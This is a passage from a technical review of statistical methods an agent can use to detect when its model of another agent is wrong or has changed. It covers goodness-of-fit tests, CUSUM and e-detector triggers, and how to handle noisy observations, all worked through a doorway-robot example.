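- *z*₃ is Σₐ min[*F*(*a*), *M*(*a*)], where *F*(*a*) is how often the agent took action *a* and *M*(*a*) is the average probability the model gave to it. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two, so it is a frequency comparison.

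The test then runs as follows.

1. After each action, the observer records the action and the probabilities that the model gave for that step.
2. It draws artificial actions from the same probabilities, and so builds up one reference sequence and *N* further sequences (50 in the main experiments). Every draw uses the real history, so the sequences show what the model would have done in the situations that actually arose.
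3. It computes a test statistic for the real sequence and for each of the *N* artificial ones. For a sequence *a*, with *a*[τ] standing for its first τ actions and *r* for the reference sequence, the statistic is *T*(*a*) = (1/*t*) Σ (*z*(*a*[τ]) − *z*(*r*[τ])), summed over τ from 1 to *t*. If the observer uses several scores, it averages their differences.
4. It fits a smooth curve *f* to the *N* artificial values.
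5. It takes as its approximate p-value the height of the curve at the real sequence's value, divided by the height of the curve at its peak. If the result is below the significance level, it rejects the model.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, which is a normal distribution that can lean to one side:

*f*(*x*) = (2/ω) φ((*x* − ξ)/ω) Φ(κ(*x* − ξ)/ω).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and ξ, ω and κ set the location, width and skew. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose the skew-normal distribution because the statistic can be heavily skewed early in an interaction but approaches a normal distribution in a long one. Their proof treats the terms of the sum as independent, but each term reuses the actions from the previous one, so they are not independent. The conclusion still holds for *z*₁ and *z*₂ because the statistic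 can be rewritten as a weighted sum of separate draws, one per step.

Early actions carry more weight in that sum because they enter more of its terms. After five steps, the first action carries 46 per cent of the weight and the fifth carries 4 per cent. In a long record, the last tenth of the actions together carry only about half a per cent. The test is therefore much better at detecting a model that was wrong from the start than one that has recently become wrong.

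The approximate p-value also differs from an ordinary one because it compares heights on the curve instead of measuring the area in the tail. On a normal curve, the height falls to 1 per cent of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre. A correct model would produce a value at least that far out only 0.24 per cent of the time, so a single check at a nominal level of 1 per cent would reject a correct model less often than that level suggests.

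### Consistent and perfect scores

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe two properties a score can have. A score is consistent if no other model has a higher expected score than the model that actually produced the actions. It is perfect if, in addition, no other model ties with the true one. They do not know whether a perfect score exists for behaviour in general, so they combine several imperfect scores, hoping that a wrong model that passes one will fail another.

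They describe *z*₁ as generally consistent, but it isn't by their own definition. A model that gives every action the same probability gets the maximum *z*₁ of 1 whatever the agent does. If the other robot yields with probability 0.8, the correct model scores 0.85 on average, while a model that assigns 0.5 scores 1. That model also scores 1 on *z*₂.

The test is still valid despite this, because it compares the real sequence only with sequences drawn from the model under test and never compares two models' scores. But if a model always gives yielding a probability of 0.5, every possible sequence has the same *z*₁ and the same *z*₂ under it, so neither score can lead the observer to reject it. The observer then needs *z*₃, which would show that the robot yields more often than the model predicts.

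### Five actions worked through

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduce the problem with a short record of an agent choosing among three actions. The table adds the terms of *z*₁ to this record. The last column gives the average value of each term if the model is right. In the first row, for example, this average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.77.

| Step | Model's probabilities for actions 1, 2, 3 | Action taken | Term of *z*₁ | Expected term |
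|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.47 | 0.81 |

The agent took the most likely action only once, and the first score is well below its expected value. The second score is also lower than expected, at 0.77 against 0.86. The frequencies do not suggest that the model is wrong. The agent took the three actions 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the time, against average predictions of 32, 22 and 46 per cent, which gives a *z*₃ of 0.82. If the model were right, about two-thirds of sequences would have a *z*₃ of 0.82 or lower.

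With only five steps, one can list every possible sequence and add up the probabilities of those with a *z*₁ of 0.47 or less. The total is 0.3 per cent, which seems low enough to reject the model at the 1 per cent level. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's procedure, using a skew-normal curve with the right mean, variance and skewness, gives a p-value of about 4 per cent, so the observer would keep the model. Most of the difference arises because the procedure compares heights of the curve instead of tail areas.

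A decision that depends on such a detail is not secure. A more basic reason for caution is that the p-value is not the probability that the model is right. Suppose the observer was 99 per cent sure of its model beforehand, and the only alternative it considered seriously was an agent that picks each action with probability one third. The five actions are 8.6 times as likely under the alternative. After seeing them, the observer should still be 92 per cent sure of its model, but if it had started out 50 per cent sure, it should now be about 90 per cent sure that the model is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining p-values with other evidence, and suggest that an observer which persistently rejects its model should construct another or fall back on a safe default plan.

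### What the experiments found

Their first experiments used agents whose action probabilities were drawn at random at each step, independently of earlier events. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps. The observer's model was exactly right in half of the interactions and was another randomly generated behaviour in the rest. They repeated this with 2, 10 and 20 actions, at a significance level of 0.01, and measured the percentage of steps at which the test gave the correct verdict.

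Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for most combinations of scores, and it did not fall as the number of actions rose. The main exception was *z*₃ alone, which rarely rejected a wrong model. Over a long record, any two of these random behaviours use every action about equally often, so their frequencies match. Adding *z*₁ fixed this. Adding only *z*₂ also worked, but needed much more evidence with 10 or 20 actions. Increasing the number of artificial sequences from 10 to 50 raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent, and increasing it to 100 made almost no further difference. The test took under 10 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, even when it refitted the curve.

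Accuracy per step can be high even when a test rejects a wrong model late or sometimes rejects a correct one. If the test took 100 steps to reject a wrong model and then rejected it at every later step, it would still be 99 per cent accurate over 10,000 steps. At the doorway, the observer loses 50 points from a delay of 100 meetings with a robot that yields half the time. For a correct model, 99 per cent accuracy over 10,000 steps allows 100 false rejections, and a single one does damage if the observer rewrites its model at once. A p-value keeps its usual meaning only if it is checked once, at a time chosen in advance, but this test produces a new p-value after every action.

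The second set of experiments used agents that respond to what the observer does. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 simple games, each with two players and two actions, and automatically generated three kinds of agents for each game: leaders and followers, decision trees, and neural networks. They ran ten interactions of 10,000 steps for each kind of agent in each game. The test still generally accepted correct models, but it had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones, whichever scores they used.

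In a decision tree, the other agent's action depends on which branch the observer's past actions lead down. If the observer's actions never lead down a certain branch, a model that is wrong only about that branch makes no wrong predictions, and no statistic computed from the record can reveal the error. The doorway observer has the same problem if the other robot would stop yielding after the observer politely waited twice in a row, but the observer always goes first.

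Accuracy on wrong models improved considerably when the observer acted at random instead, especially for the decision trees. It stayed relatively low for the neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities. In that case, the model is formally wrong but probably good enough to use.

### Hidden information and the choice of statistic

The test requires a model that uses the observer's information to give a single set of probabilities for the other agent's actions. The observer may include a guess about something it cannot see, such as the other agent's payoffs, as long as its observations fully determine the guess. If the hidden quantity varies at random, the prediction also becomes random. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy do not cover that case, though they note that it matters especially for robots, whose observations are often noisy.

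The observer can fall back on an average, but an average can hide a regular pattern, as with the robot that yields only when it is empty. Suppose the other robot yields at eight meetings, refuses at two because its battery is low, then recharges and repeats the cycle. A model that always gives yielding a probability of 0.8 has the right frequency. Because that probability never changes, all three scores depend only on how often the robot yields. Over a long record, they therefore give no reason to reject the model, even though every refusal is predictable.

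A different statistic, the fraction of refusals followed by another refusal, would reveal the pattern immediately. Under the model it should be one in five, whereas here it is about half. The general method allows such a statistic, but somebody has to think of it.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. It models the step-by-step records of language-model agents as Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the current one. Its test includes a check that compares how long the real and modelled agents take to reach an end point, and another that uses the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. On 15 generated sets of records in which the next step depended on the previous two, the first check never rejected the simple chain and the second always did. When the simple chain was correct, the combined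 test accepted it in all 30 sets.

### Letting a language model propose the criticism

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find statistics that might expose a fault in a statistical model. The language model is given a description of the data and the statistical model's code, and writes short programs that each compute one number. The system runs each program on the real data and on many data sets simulated from the statistical model. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose number is at least as high as the real one.

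Li and colleagues use the language model only to choose what to look for, and use an ordinary statistical test to judge whether the fault is real. Trying many statistics makes a false discovery more likely. With 24 independent statistics and a correct model, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 per cent level. They therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the significance level by the number of statistics.

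They tested the system on synthetic data with known faults, such as many extreme values paired with a model that assumes a normal distribution. At every false-alarm rate, it found more of the faults than a standard check of the mean and variance. When the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen significance level. On real data sets, another language model used the criticisms to revise models written by experts, and the revised model predicted better by more than two standard errors in 82 per cent of cases. Many of the useful statistics were computed on one part of the data at a time, for example to compare the spread of measurements taken on different floors of a house. The equivalent at the doorway would be to compute separately how often loaded robots and empty robots yield, which would expose the model that has the two the wrong way round.

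These experiments did not involve agents. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) came closer by applying the same idea to models of human choices. In one task, people saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. A critic agent wrote eight statistics to find differences between people's choices and those of the best current model. A second agent received the statistics that showed significant differences and proposed new models. Using 23,104 choices by 359 people, each of three separate runs produced a model that predicted the choices much better than four models based on earlier research.

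A false criticism does limited harm here, because the system keeps a new model only if it predicts well. However, the comparison with earlier models does not show how much of the gain came from the critic. The winning model was also far more complicated, with 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, while the most complex earlier model had seven in all. An observer that meets an agent only a few dozen times could not fit such a model reliably.

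An observer can also miss a model's errors by testing it on the data used to build it. If the observer estimated the robot's probability of yielding as 0.8 from 80 yields in 100 meetings, the frequency in that record will match the model exactly, even if the robot doesn't behave as the model assumes. The observer should test the model on later meetings or use a statistic it did not fit the model to, such as the number of refusals in a row.

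### Tests that specify how the model might be wrong

A test without a rival model can detect any kind of error in the model, including errors that don't matter to the observer. It would eventually reject the doorway model if the other robot began to yield every time, even though going first would still be the best choice. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests whether an agent follows a given policy by comparing that policy with an assumed deviation. At each step, the method divides the probability of the action under the deviation by its probability under the policy. The product of these ratios measures the evidence against the policy.

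If the doorway observer uses a yielding probability of 0.5 as the deviation, each refusal multiplies the evidence against the model by 2.5 and each yield multiplies it by 0.625. A robot that always yields drives the evidence towards zero, so this harmless change never causes a rejection. However, the observer has to specify in advance what kind of change it is looking for. Gauthier and colleagues relax this requirement by averaging over a range of possible deviations.

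In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) estimate a deviation during play instead of specifying it in advance. Their players agree to choose actions with fixed probabilities, and each player checks the others by comparing those probabilities with the frequencies seen so far. Like other tests based on frequencies, this one ignores the order of actions. A player who has agreed to choose between two actions at random, with equal probability, could therefore alternate strictly between them without building up evidence of a breach. For this reason, their bound on how long detection takes covers only players who deviate by switching to another fixed set of probabilities.

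A test can also accumulate evidence over time without a rival model. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) does this to look for cheating at chess. It measures how far each of a player's games lies from a collection of honest games and converts the distance into a p-value. A fixed formula then turns the p-value into a factor, which is about 4.45 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.64 for a p-value of 0.5. The product of the factors is the evidence against honest play, so surprising games raise it and ordinary games lower it. Four games in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would take it past 100, the level for flagging a player with at most a 1 per cent risk of a false accusation. That limit holds even if somebody checks the product after every game, provided that the model of honest play is accurate and the games are independent.

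## Setting the threshold that triggers an update

A test measures how badly a model fits, but the observer also needs a trigger, a rule that sets the threshold at which evidence of a mismatch is enough to revise the model. Two averages describe how well a trigger works. The false-alarm interval is the average number of observations between alarms while the model is still correct, and the detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both, so it makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

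### Why a one-off test raises too many alarms

A significance level of 5 per cent limits the risk of a false alarm in a single check. If the observer runs 100 independent checks on a correct model, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, and false alarms occur on average once every 20 checks. At the 1 per cent level, they occur on average once every 100 checks, but the probability of at least one in the first 100 is still 63 per cent.

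An observer that repeats its test after every meeting at the doorway reuses most of its data each time, so its checks are not independent. False alarms come in clusters with longer gaps between them, but they still accumulate, so the observer has to choose its threshold for the whole period of monitoring.

### A fixed window

The simplest trigger looks at the last *n* meetings and compares the fraction of yields with the model's figure of 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations, each between 0 and 1, is likely to stray from its expected value:

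P(|average − expected value| ≥ κ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*κ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable risk α and solving gives the threshold, or the window needed for a given threshold:

κ = √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*),  *n* = ln(2/α) / 2κ².

The observer needs *n* = 5.30/0.045, or 118 meetings, to notice a deviation of 0.15 with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. A deviation half as large would require a window four times as long. If the observer cares only about falls in the yielding rate, it can replace ln(2/α) with ln(1/α), which shortens the window to 103 meetings.

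The detection delay depends on the size of the change as well as the window length. If the true probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the average over the last 118 meetings reaches the 0.65 threshold once about half of them come after the change. That takes 59 meetings, with a loss of about 30 points. If the probability falls only to 0.65, the average will cross the threshold only about half the time, even when all the meetings in the window come after the change.

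Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1. If the robot really yields with probability 0.8, the rate observed over 118 meetings will be off by 0.15 or more only about 0.006 per cent of the time. An exact binomial calculation shows that 50 meetings would be enough to keep the risk of an error that large to 1 per cent.

Both figures apply to a single check of the data. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over 10,000 checks, the observer can divide α by 10,000 (the Bonferroni correction). The Hoeffding window then grows only from 118 meetings to 323, because it depends on the logarithm of α.

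### Event-triggered learning in control engineering

Control engineers have built and tested such triggers. In *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues, 2018), two machines share a network, and the receiver uses a model to predict the sender's state. The sender runs the same predictor and transmits its true state only when the prediction error grows too large. If the model is right, the time between transmissions has a known average. The system starts learning a new model when the recent average differs from the known one by more than a threshold derived from Hoeffding's inequality.

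This method was tested on a pole balanced on a moving cart. Adding weights to the pole four minutes into the run made transmissions more frequent. To avoid reacting to a brief disturbance, the system learned a new model only after the actual times between transmissions had deviated from the predicted times for 120 seconds. The two then matched again.

Comparing only the average interval between transmissions can miss a wrong model. In *Event-triggered Learning*, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) show this with a model that has two errors whose effects on the average cancel. They therefore also compare the whole distribution of intervals. The trigger fires when the observed and predicted cumulative distributions differ at any point by more than √(ln(2/α)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of intervals recorded.

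We can use the same idea to detect the robot that yields at eight meetings and then refuses at two. Its refusals are alternately one and nine meetings apart, so the average gap is five, as the model predicts. But only half of the gaps are eight meetings or shorter, whereas the model predicts 83 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, about 25 gaps, or 125 meetings, are enough to detect a difference of that size.

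Hoeffding triggers can be slow in practice. *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) tests one that monitors a controller's running cost instead of its transmissions. This trigger needed a window of 2,400 steps. In a simulation with four changes, it missed one and detected the others after 435, 1,838 and 2,480 steps, even with a nominal false-alarm risk of 25 per cent. A second trigger, which used the full probability distribution of the cost, needed only 200 steps of data and detected the changes within 50 to 280 steps, with a nominal false-alarm risk of 1 per cent.

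Part of the difference arises because costs measured close together in time are statistically dependent, so the Hoeffding trigger had to discard much of the data. In a longer simulation of almost four billion steps, the second trigger misfired at a rate of less than 0.01 per cent. At that upper limit, it would misfire once every 10,000 steps, which is as often as the simulated system really changed.

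The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the resources each update uses. Beuchert, Solowjow and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems*, tracked the angle of a walking person's foot and tested their model at the 5 per cent level after every transmission. They expected about one transmission in 20 to trigger a needless update while the model was correct. This was acceptable because an update required sending only 2 or 20 numbers, and the system still cut communication by about 70 per cent.

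The threshold formulas and the waiting period carry over to models of other agents, but the setting they come from is easier in two ways. The sender is the machine being modelled, and it helps find the error by checking the receiver's model against its own state. Engineers can also run a learning experiment by driving the machine with a signal chosen to reveal its dynamics. An observer of an independent agent has to detect the mismatch from outside, and the agent may respond to whatever the observer does to learn more.

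### The cumulative-sum rule

A fixed window gives equal weight to the last *n* meetings and none to earlier ones, although the observer does not know when the change occurred. Under the cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, the data determine how far back the observer looks. The basic form of the rule requires the observer to specify the behaviour expected after a change.

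Suppose the observer is watching for a fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Each meeting contributes a log-likelihood ratio ℓ, the logarithm of the action's probability after the change divided by its probability before:

- a refusal contributes ln(0.5/0.2) = +0.916;
- a yield contributes ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470.

If the change came just after meeting *k*, the evidence for it is the sum of these values from meeting *k* + 1 onwards. Since *k* is unknown, the observer takes the largest such sum over all possible values of *k*. It doesn't have to recalculate every sum, because a simple update gives the same alarms:

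*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with *S*₀ = 0.

The observer raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches the threshold *h*. Without the reset at zero, a long run of correct predictions would push the sum far below zero, and after a change it would have to climb back to zero before it could rise to *h*.

While the robot yields with probability 0.8, the average step is 0.2 × 0.916 − 0.8 × 0.470 = −0.193, so the sum stays near zero. Once the probability falls to 0.5, the average step becomes 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = +0.223, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old in nats (units based on natural logarithms). With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, the delay is about 6.91/0.223 = 31 meetings. Starting from zero, three refusals in a row raise the sum only to 2.75, and it takes eight in a row to trigger an alarm.

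In general, a threshold of ln γ guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least γ and gives a delay of about ln γ divided by the divergence (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022, *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*). A betting argument explains the guarantee. At every meeting, the observer stakes one new point on a bet that the robot has just changed, and leaves all earlier stakes and winnings in play. A refusal multiplies the points in play by 2.5, and a yield multiplies them by 0.625. If the model is correct, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the points in play equal, on average, the number staked so far. When the CUSUM reaches ln 1000, one of these bets is worth at least 1,000 points, so the observer must have played at least 1,000 meetings on average.

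The guarantee is a lower limit. If we count a refusal as two steps up and a yield as one step down (the true ratio is 1.95), the false-alarm interval at this doorway is about 10,000 meetings and the delay is about 30. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) includes a formula for the longest possible average delay, which is 39 meetings here.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Gary Lorden's work, explains that no trigger with a given false-alarm interval has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging triggers by their worst-case average delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard if the observations are independent and the observer knows the behaviour before and after the change.

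The table gives the approximate delay for other changes from 0.8, with a threshold of ln 1000 and a CUSUM designed for the change that occurs.

| Probability of yielding after the change | Evidence per meeting (nats) | Delay (meetings) | Points lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 245 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.061 | 113 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 31 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.583 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1.146 | 6 | 10 |

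The observer notices the largest change so quickly that it does not cause the largest total loss. The fall to 0.65 goes unnoticed for over 100 meetings, but the total loss is small because the observer loses only 0.05 points per meeting.

A CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 0.5 also reacts to other changes. Its average step is positive whenever the robot yields with probability below 0.661, just below the 2/3 at which going first stops being worthwhile. A fall to 0.7 is harmless, but at that probability random runs of refusals will still raise an alarm about every 280 meetings.

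The same figure applies if nothing has changed and the observer's estimate was wrong from the start. An observer that believes the yield rate is 0.8 when it is actually 0.7 raises a false alarm about every 280 meetings instead of every 10,000. An estimate from only 100 meetings could easily be off by several percentage points, and misreading yields as refusals would cause the same problem.

### Working out the threshold from costs

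A false-alarm interval of 1,000 is a round number with no special merit. If the observer can put a price on delays and false alarms, it can calculate the best threshold. Let *c* be the cost of each meeting of delay, *F* the cost of a false alarm, *D* the average number of meetings between real changes, and *I* the evidence per meeting after a change. The delay is about *h*/*I* meetings, and false alarms occur at most about once every *e*ʰ meetings, so the average cost per meeting is roughly

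*C*(*h*) = *c* *h* / (*I* *D*) + *F* *e*⁻ʰ.

Raising the threshold increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when

*h* = ln(*F* *D* *I* / *c*).

After a fall to 0.5, the observer loses 0.5 points for each meeting of delay. Suppose a false alarm makes it wait 20 meetings while it re-estimates the model, losing 0.4 points at each, or 8 in all. If a change comes every 500 meetings on average, the best threshold is ln(8 × 500 × 0.223/0.5) = ln 1,785, or about 7.5, which gives a delay of about 34 meetings.

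The observer needs only rough estimates of the losses. Doubling the loss assigned to a false alarm raises the threshold by ln 2, or 0.69, which adds only three meetings to the delay. Overestimating the time between changes tenfold adds about ten meetings.

The formula sets the threshold too high because it uses the guaranteed false-alarm interval, and the real interval is about ten times longer. With more accurate intervals and delays, the best threshold is about 5.2, and the total loss is about 13 points per 500 meetings, compared with 16 at a threshold of 7.5. An observer can correct for the error by simulating actions from its own model and counting the false alarms at several thresholds.

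The best threshold also depends on how often real changes occur. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) describes a simulation in which a learner with a fixed threshold did well at first. Over longer runs, it accumulated false alarms, and each one made it restart and discard useful data. A learner that raised its threshold over time eventually did better. The simulation contained only one change, so longer runs brought more opportunities for false alarms but no more real changes to detect. This reason for raising the threshold does not apply if the other robot keeps changing at a steady rate.

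### When the new behaviour is unknown

An observer rarely knows in advance how the other agent will behave after a change. To compute the generalised likelihood ratio, the observer tries every possible time of change and, for each, the new behaviour that best fits the actions since then. At the doorway, the evidence for a change at a given time is the number of meetings since then multiplied by the divergence between the observed yielding rate and the model's. Ten yields in the last 20 meetings give 20 × 0.223 = 4.46. The observer can restrict the search to yielding probabilities below 2/3, to look only for changes that would make waiting better.

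This method has two drawbacks. Choosing the new behaviour to fit the data after seeing them exaggerates the evidence, so ln γ is no longer a safe threshold. The computation also grows with the length of the record, unless the observer considers only recent times of change. Xie, Moustakides and Xie propose a method that needs less computation, in which the observer estimates the new behaviour from a short window of recent observations and uses the estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update. Each estimate uses only earlier observations, so the bets described above remain fair.

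Some learners add up how surprising each observation is under the current model, which doesn't require specifying the new behaviour. *Black-Mamba* (2026) keeps a running total of surprise that gradually decays, and updates the learner's memory when the total crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold or making the total decay faster reduces false updates. Like the first two scores in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, the total is uninformative if the model gives every action the same probability.

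Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability that a change happened at each possible time. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007), the observer keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. If changes come at random, once every 500 meetings on average, a run has a 1/500 chance of ending at each meeting, however long it has lasted. After each action, the observer updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

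Suppose the observer is sure that the robot has been yielding with probability 0.8, and considers every yielding probability equally likely after a change. After three refusals in a row, the probability that the robot has changed is 0.08. It rises to 0.25 after four and 0.58 after five. The observer can use these probabilities to choose its action, without a separate alarm. After three refusals, the overall probability that the robot will yield next time is 0.75, so the observer still goes first. After four, that probability falls to 0.64 and the observer waits.

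The response is quick, but it depends on assumptions about how often the robot changes and what it does afterwards, and it carries no guaranteed false-alarm interval. The list of possible run lengths also grows by one at every step. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), which builds the method into an agent that learns which actions pay best, describes dropping the least likely run lengths to save memory. Accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions either, as Shukla and colleagues found with a Bayesian filter that allows for switches. (Detectors designed specifically for switching opponents also use states and rewards.)

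### Detectors with a guarantee under continuous checking

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the betting argument to cases where the observer knows much less about the behaviour before and after a change. An e-detector is a quantity *M* that starts at zero, never becomes negative, and satisfies

E[*M*τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule the observer might use to choose the time τ at which it stops, as long as no change has occurred. In words, the average value of *M* on stopping is never greater than the average number of observations so far. If the observer raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1,000, the false-alarm interval is therefore at least 1,000. The total money on the table in the betting argument is an e-detector. The CUSUM tracks only the most valuable single bet, so at the same threshold the total raises the alarm at least as soon, with the same guarantee.

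Each bet only has to be fair or unfavourable given everything that has happened so far, so the observations need not be independent or follow one fixed distribution. This suits behaviour models whose predictions depend on the situation, for example on whether the robot is carrying a load, because the observer can set fair odds for each case and add all the meetings to the same total.

A rule can have a long average interval before a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm at the first meeting half the time, and otherwise at meeting 1,999, has an average interval of 1,000 meetings. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors exclude such rules. With a threshold of *b*, the probability of a false alarm within the first *t* meetings is at most *t*/*b*, so a threshold of 1,000 limits the risk in the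 first 100 meetings to 10 per cent.

The observer could go further and limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but Shin and colleagues point out that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. An observer that expects to work beside the same robot for years would usually do better to accept an occasional false alarm.

E-detectors can also easily handle a change of unknown size, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The observer could run four at once, for falls to 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 1,000. The average must reach 1,000 by the time any one of them reaches 4,000, so not knowing which of the four changes to expect adds at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the evidence needed. After a fall to 0.5, gathering that much extra evidence takes about six more meetings.

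The behaviour before the change can be uncertain too. Shin and colleagues track the points difference in each game for the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assume only that the difference never exceeds 80 points and that its average before the change is −1 or lower, and they look for the average to rise above +1. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the detector finds an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

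At the doorway, going first is never worse than waiting if the robot yields with probability 2/3 or more, so the observer can treat any probability in that range as "no change". To look for a fall to 0.5, the observer multiplies each bet by 0.75 after a yield and by 1.5 after a refusal. These odds are fair at 2/3 and unfavourable at any higher probability. The false-alarm interval is therefore at least 1,000 as long as the robot's probability of yielding never drops below 2/3, even if its behaviour varies.

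This protection slows detection. After the probability falls to 0.5, each meeting provides only 0.059 nats of evidence, and the delay rises from 31 meetings to about 117, which loses nearly 60 points. For independent observations, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that when the false-alarm interval γ is long, the delay of any trigger is at least about ln γ divided by the divergence between the new behaviour and the closest behaviour that counts as "no change". An observer with a good estimate can shorten the delay by counting fewer behaviours as "no change". If it counts only probabilities of 0.75 or more, the delay is about 48 meetings.

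Sometimes the observer cannot say in advance which behaviours belong before a change and which after. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) proposes detectors that don't require that division. They measure the evidence against each candidate for unchanged behaviour and use the weakest, so an alarm means that no single candidate fits the whole record well. The method also covers changes in how one observation depends on the last, so it could detect that a robot's refusals had begun to cluster together, even if the robot still yielded at eight meetings in ten.

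## Allowing for noisy and missing observations

The triggers described so far assume that the record of the other robot's actions is correct. But a camera can misread or miss an action, and an observer that ignores this may mistake the camera's errors for errors in its model.

### Random choices and misread actions

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of noise in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a mis-implementation, a player means to cooperate but defects, and the accidental move determines the payoffs. In a misperception, the player makes the intended move and only the other player's record of it is wrong.

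At the doorway, a robot that always means to yield but slips forward one time in five has a true yielding probability of 0.8. Each slip is a real refusal, and the observer loses 2 points if it goes first, so the behaviour model should include slips. When the camera records a yield as a refusal, the error itself loses the observer no points, and it belongs in a separate model of the camera.

Suppose the camera misreads 10 per cent of actions at random, in either direction, and the observer relies on the camera alone. If the robot yields with probability *p*, the recorded rate of yielding is

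*r* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

If a robot yields with probability 0.8, as the model predicts, the observer will record a rate of 0.74. After 1,000 meetings, the observer will have recorded about 740 yields where the model predicts 800. That is nearly five standard deviations too few, so the observer would reject a correct model. Recording errors can also change the observer's decision. If a robot yields with probability 0.7, the recorded rate is 0.66. At that rate the observer would wait, although going first would earn an average of 0.1 per meeting.

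Sensor errors can also hide a mismatch. If a dirty lens makes the camera record 60 per cent of refusals as yields, a robot whose yielding probability has fallen to 0.5 will have a recorded rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. This matches the old model's prediction exactly, even though the observer is losing half a point per meeting.

### Scoring the readings instead of the actions

The remedy is an observation model, *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of each reading *o* when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The observer uses it to turn the behaviour model *m* into a prediction about readings:

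*m̃*(*o* | *s*) = Σₐ *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) *m*(*a* | *s*).

It then scores the record against *m̃*. The earlier tests still work as long as they use readings throughout. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, for example, the artificial sequences would consist of simulated readings.

For the CUSUM rule, the observer converts the probabilities before and after the change into recorded rates, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 becomes a fall from 0.74 to 0.5. A recorded refusal now contributes ln(0.5/0.26) = +0.654 and a recorded yield ln(0.5/0.74) = −0.392. In the betting argument, these multiply the points in play by 1.923 and 0.676 respectively. The bet is still fair while the model is correct, because 0.26 × 1.923 + 0.74 × 0.676 = 1, so a threshold of ln 1000 still guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 meetings. But after the change, each meeting provides on average only 0.5 × 0.654 − 0.5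 × 0.392 = 0.131 nats of evidence, compared with 0.223 before noise was included. The delay therefore grows from 31 meetings to 6.91/0.131, or about 53.

An observer that ignores the misreading keeps the old multipliers, 2.5 for a refusal and 0.625 for a yield. Their average is now 0.26 × 2.5 + 0.74 × 0.625 = 1.11, so the points in play tend to grow by 11 per cent per meeting even though the robot has not changed. To find what guarantee is left, one raises both multipliers to a power λ that makes the bet fair again:

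0.26 × 2.5^λ + 0.74 × 0.625^λ = 1, which gives λ ≈ 0.535.

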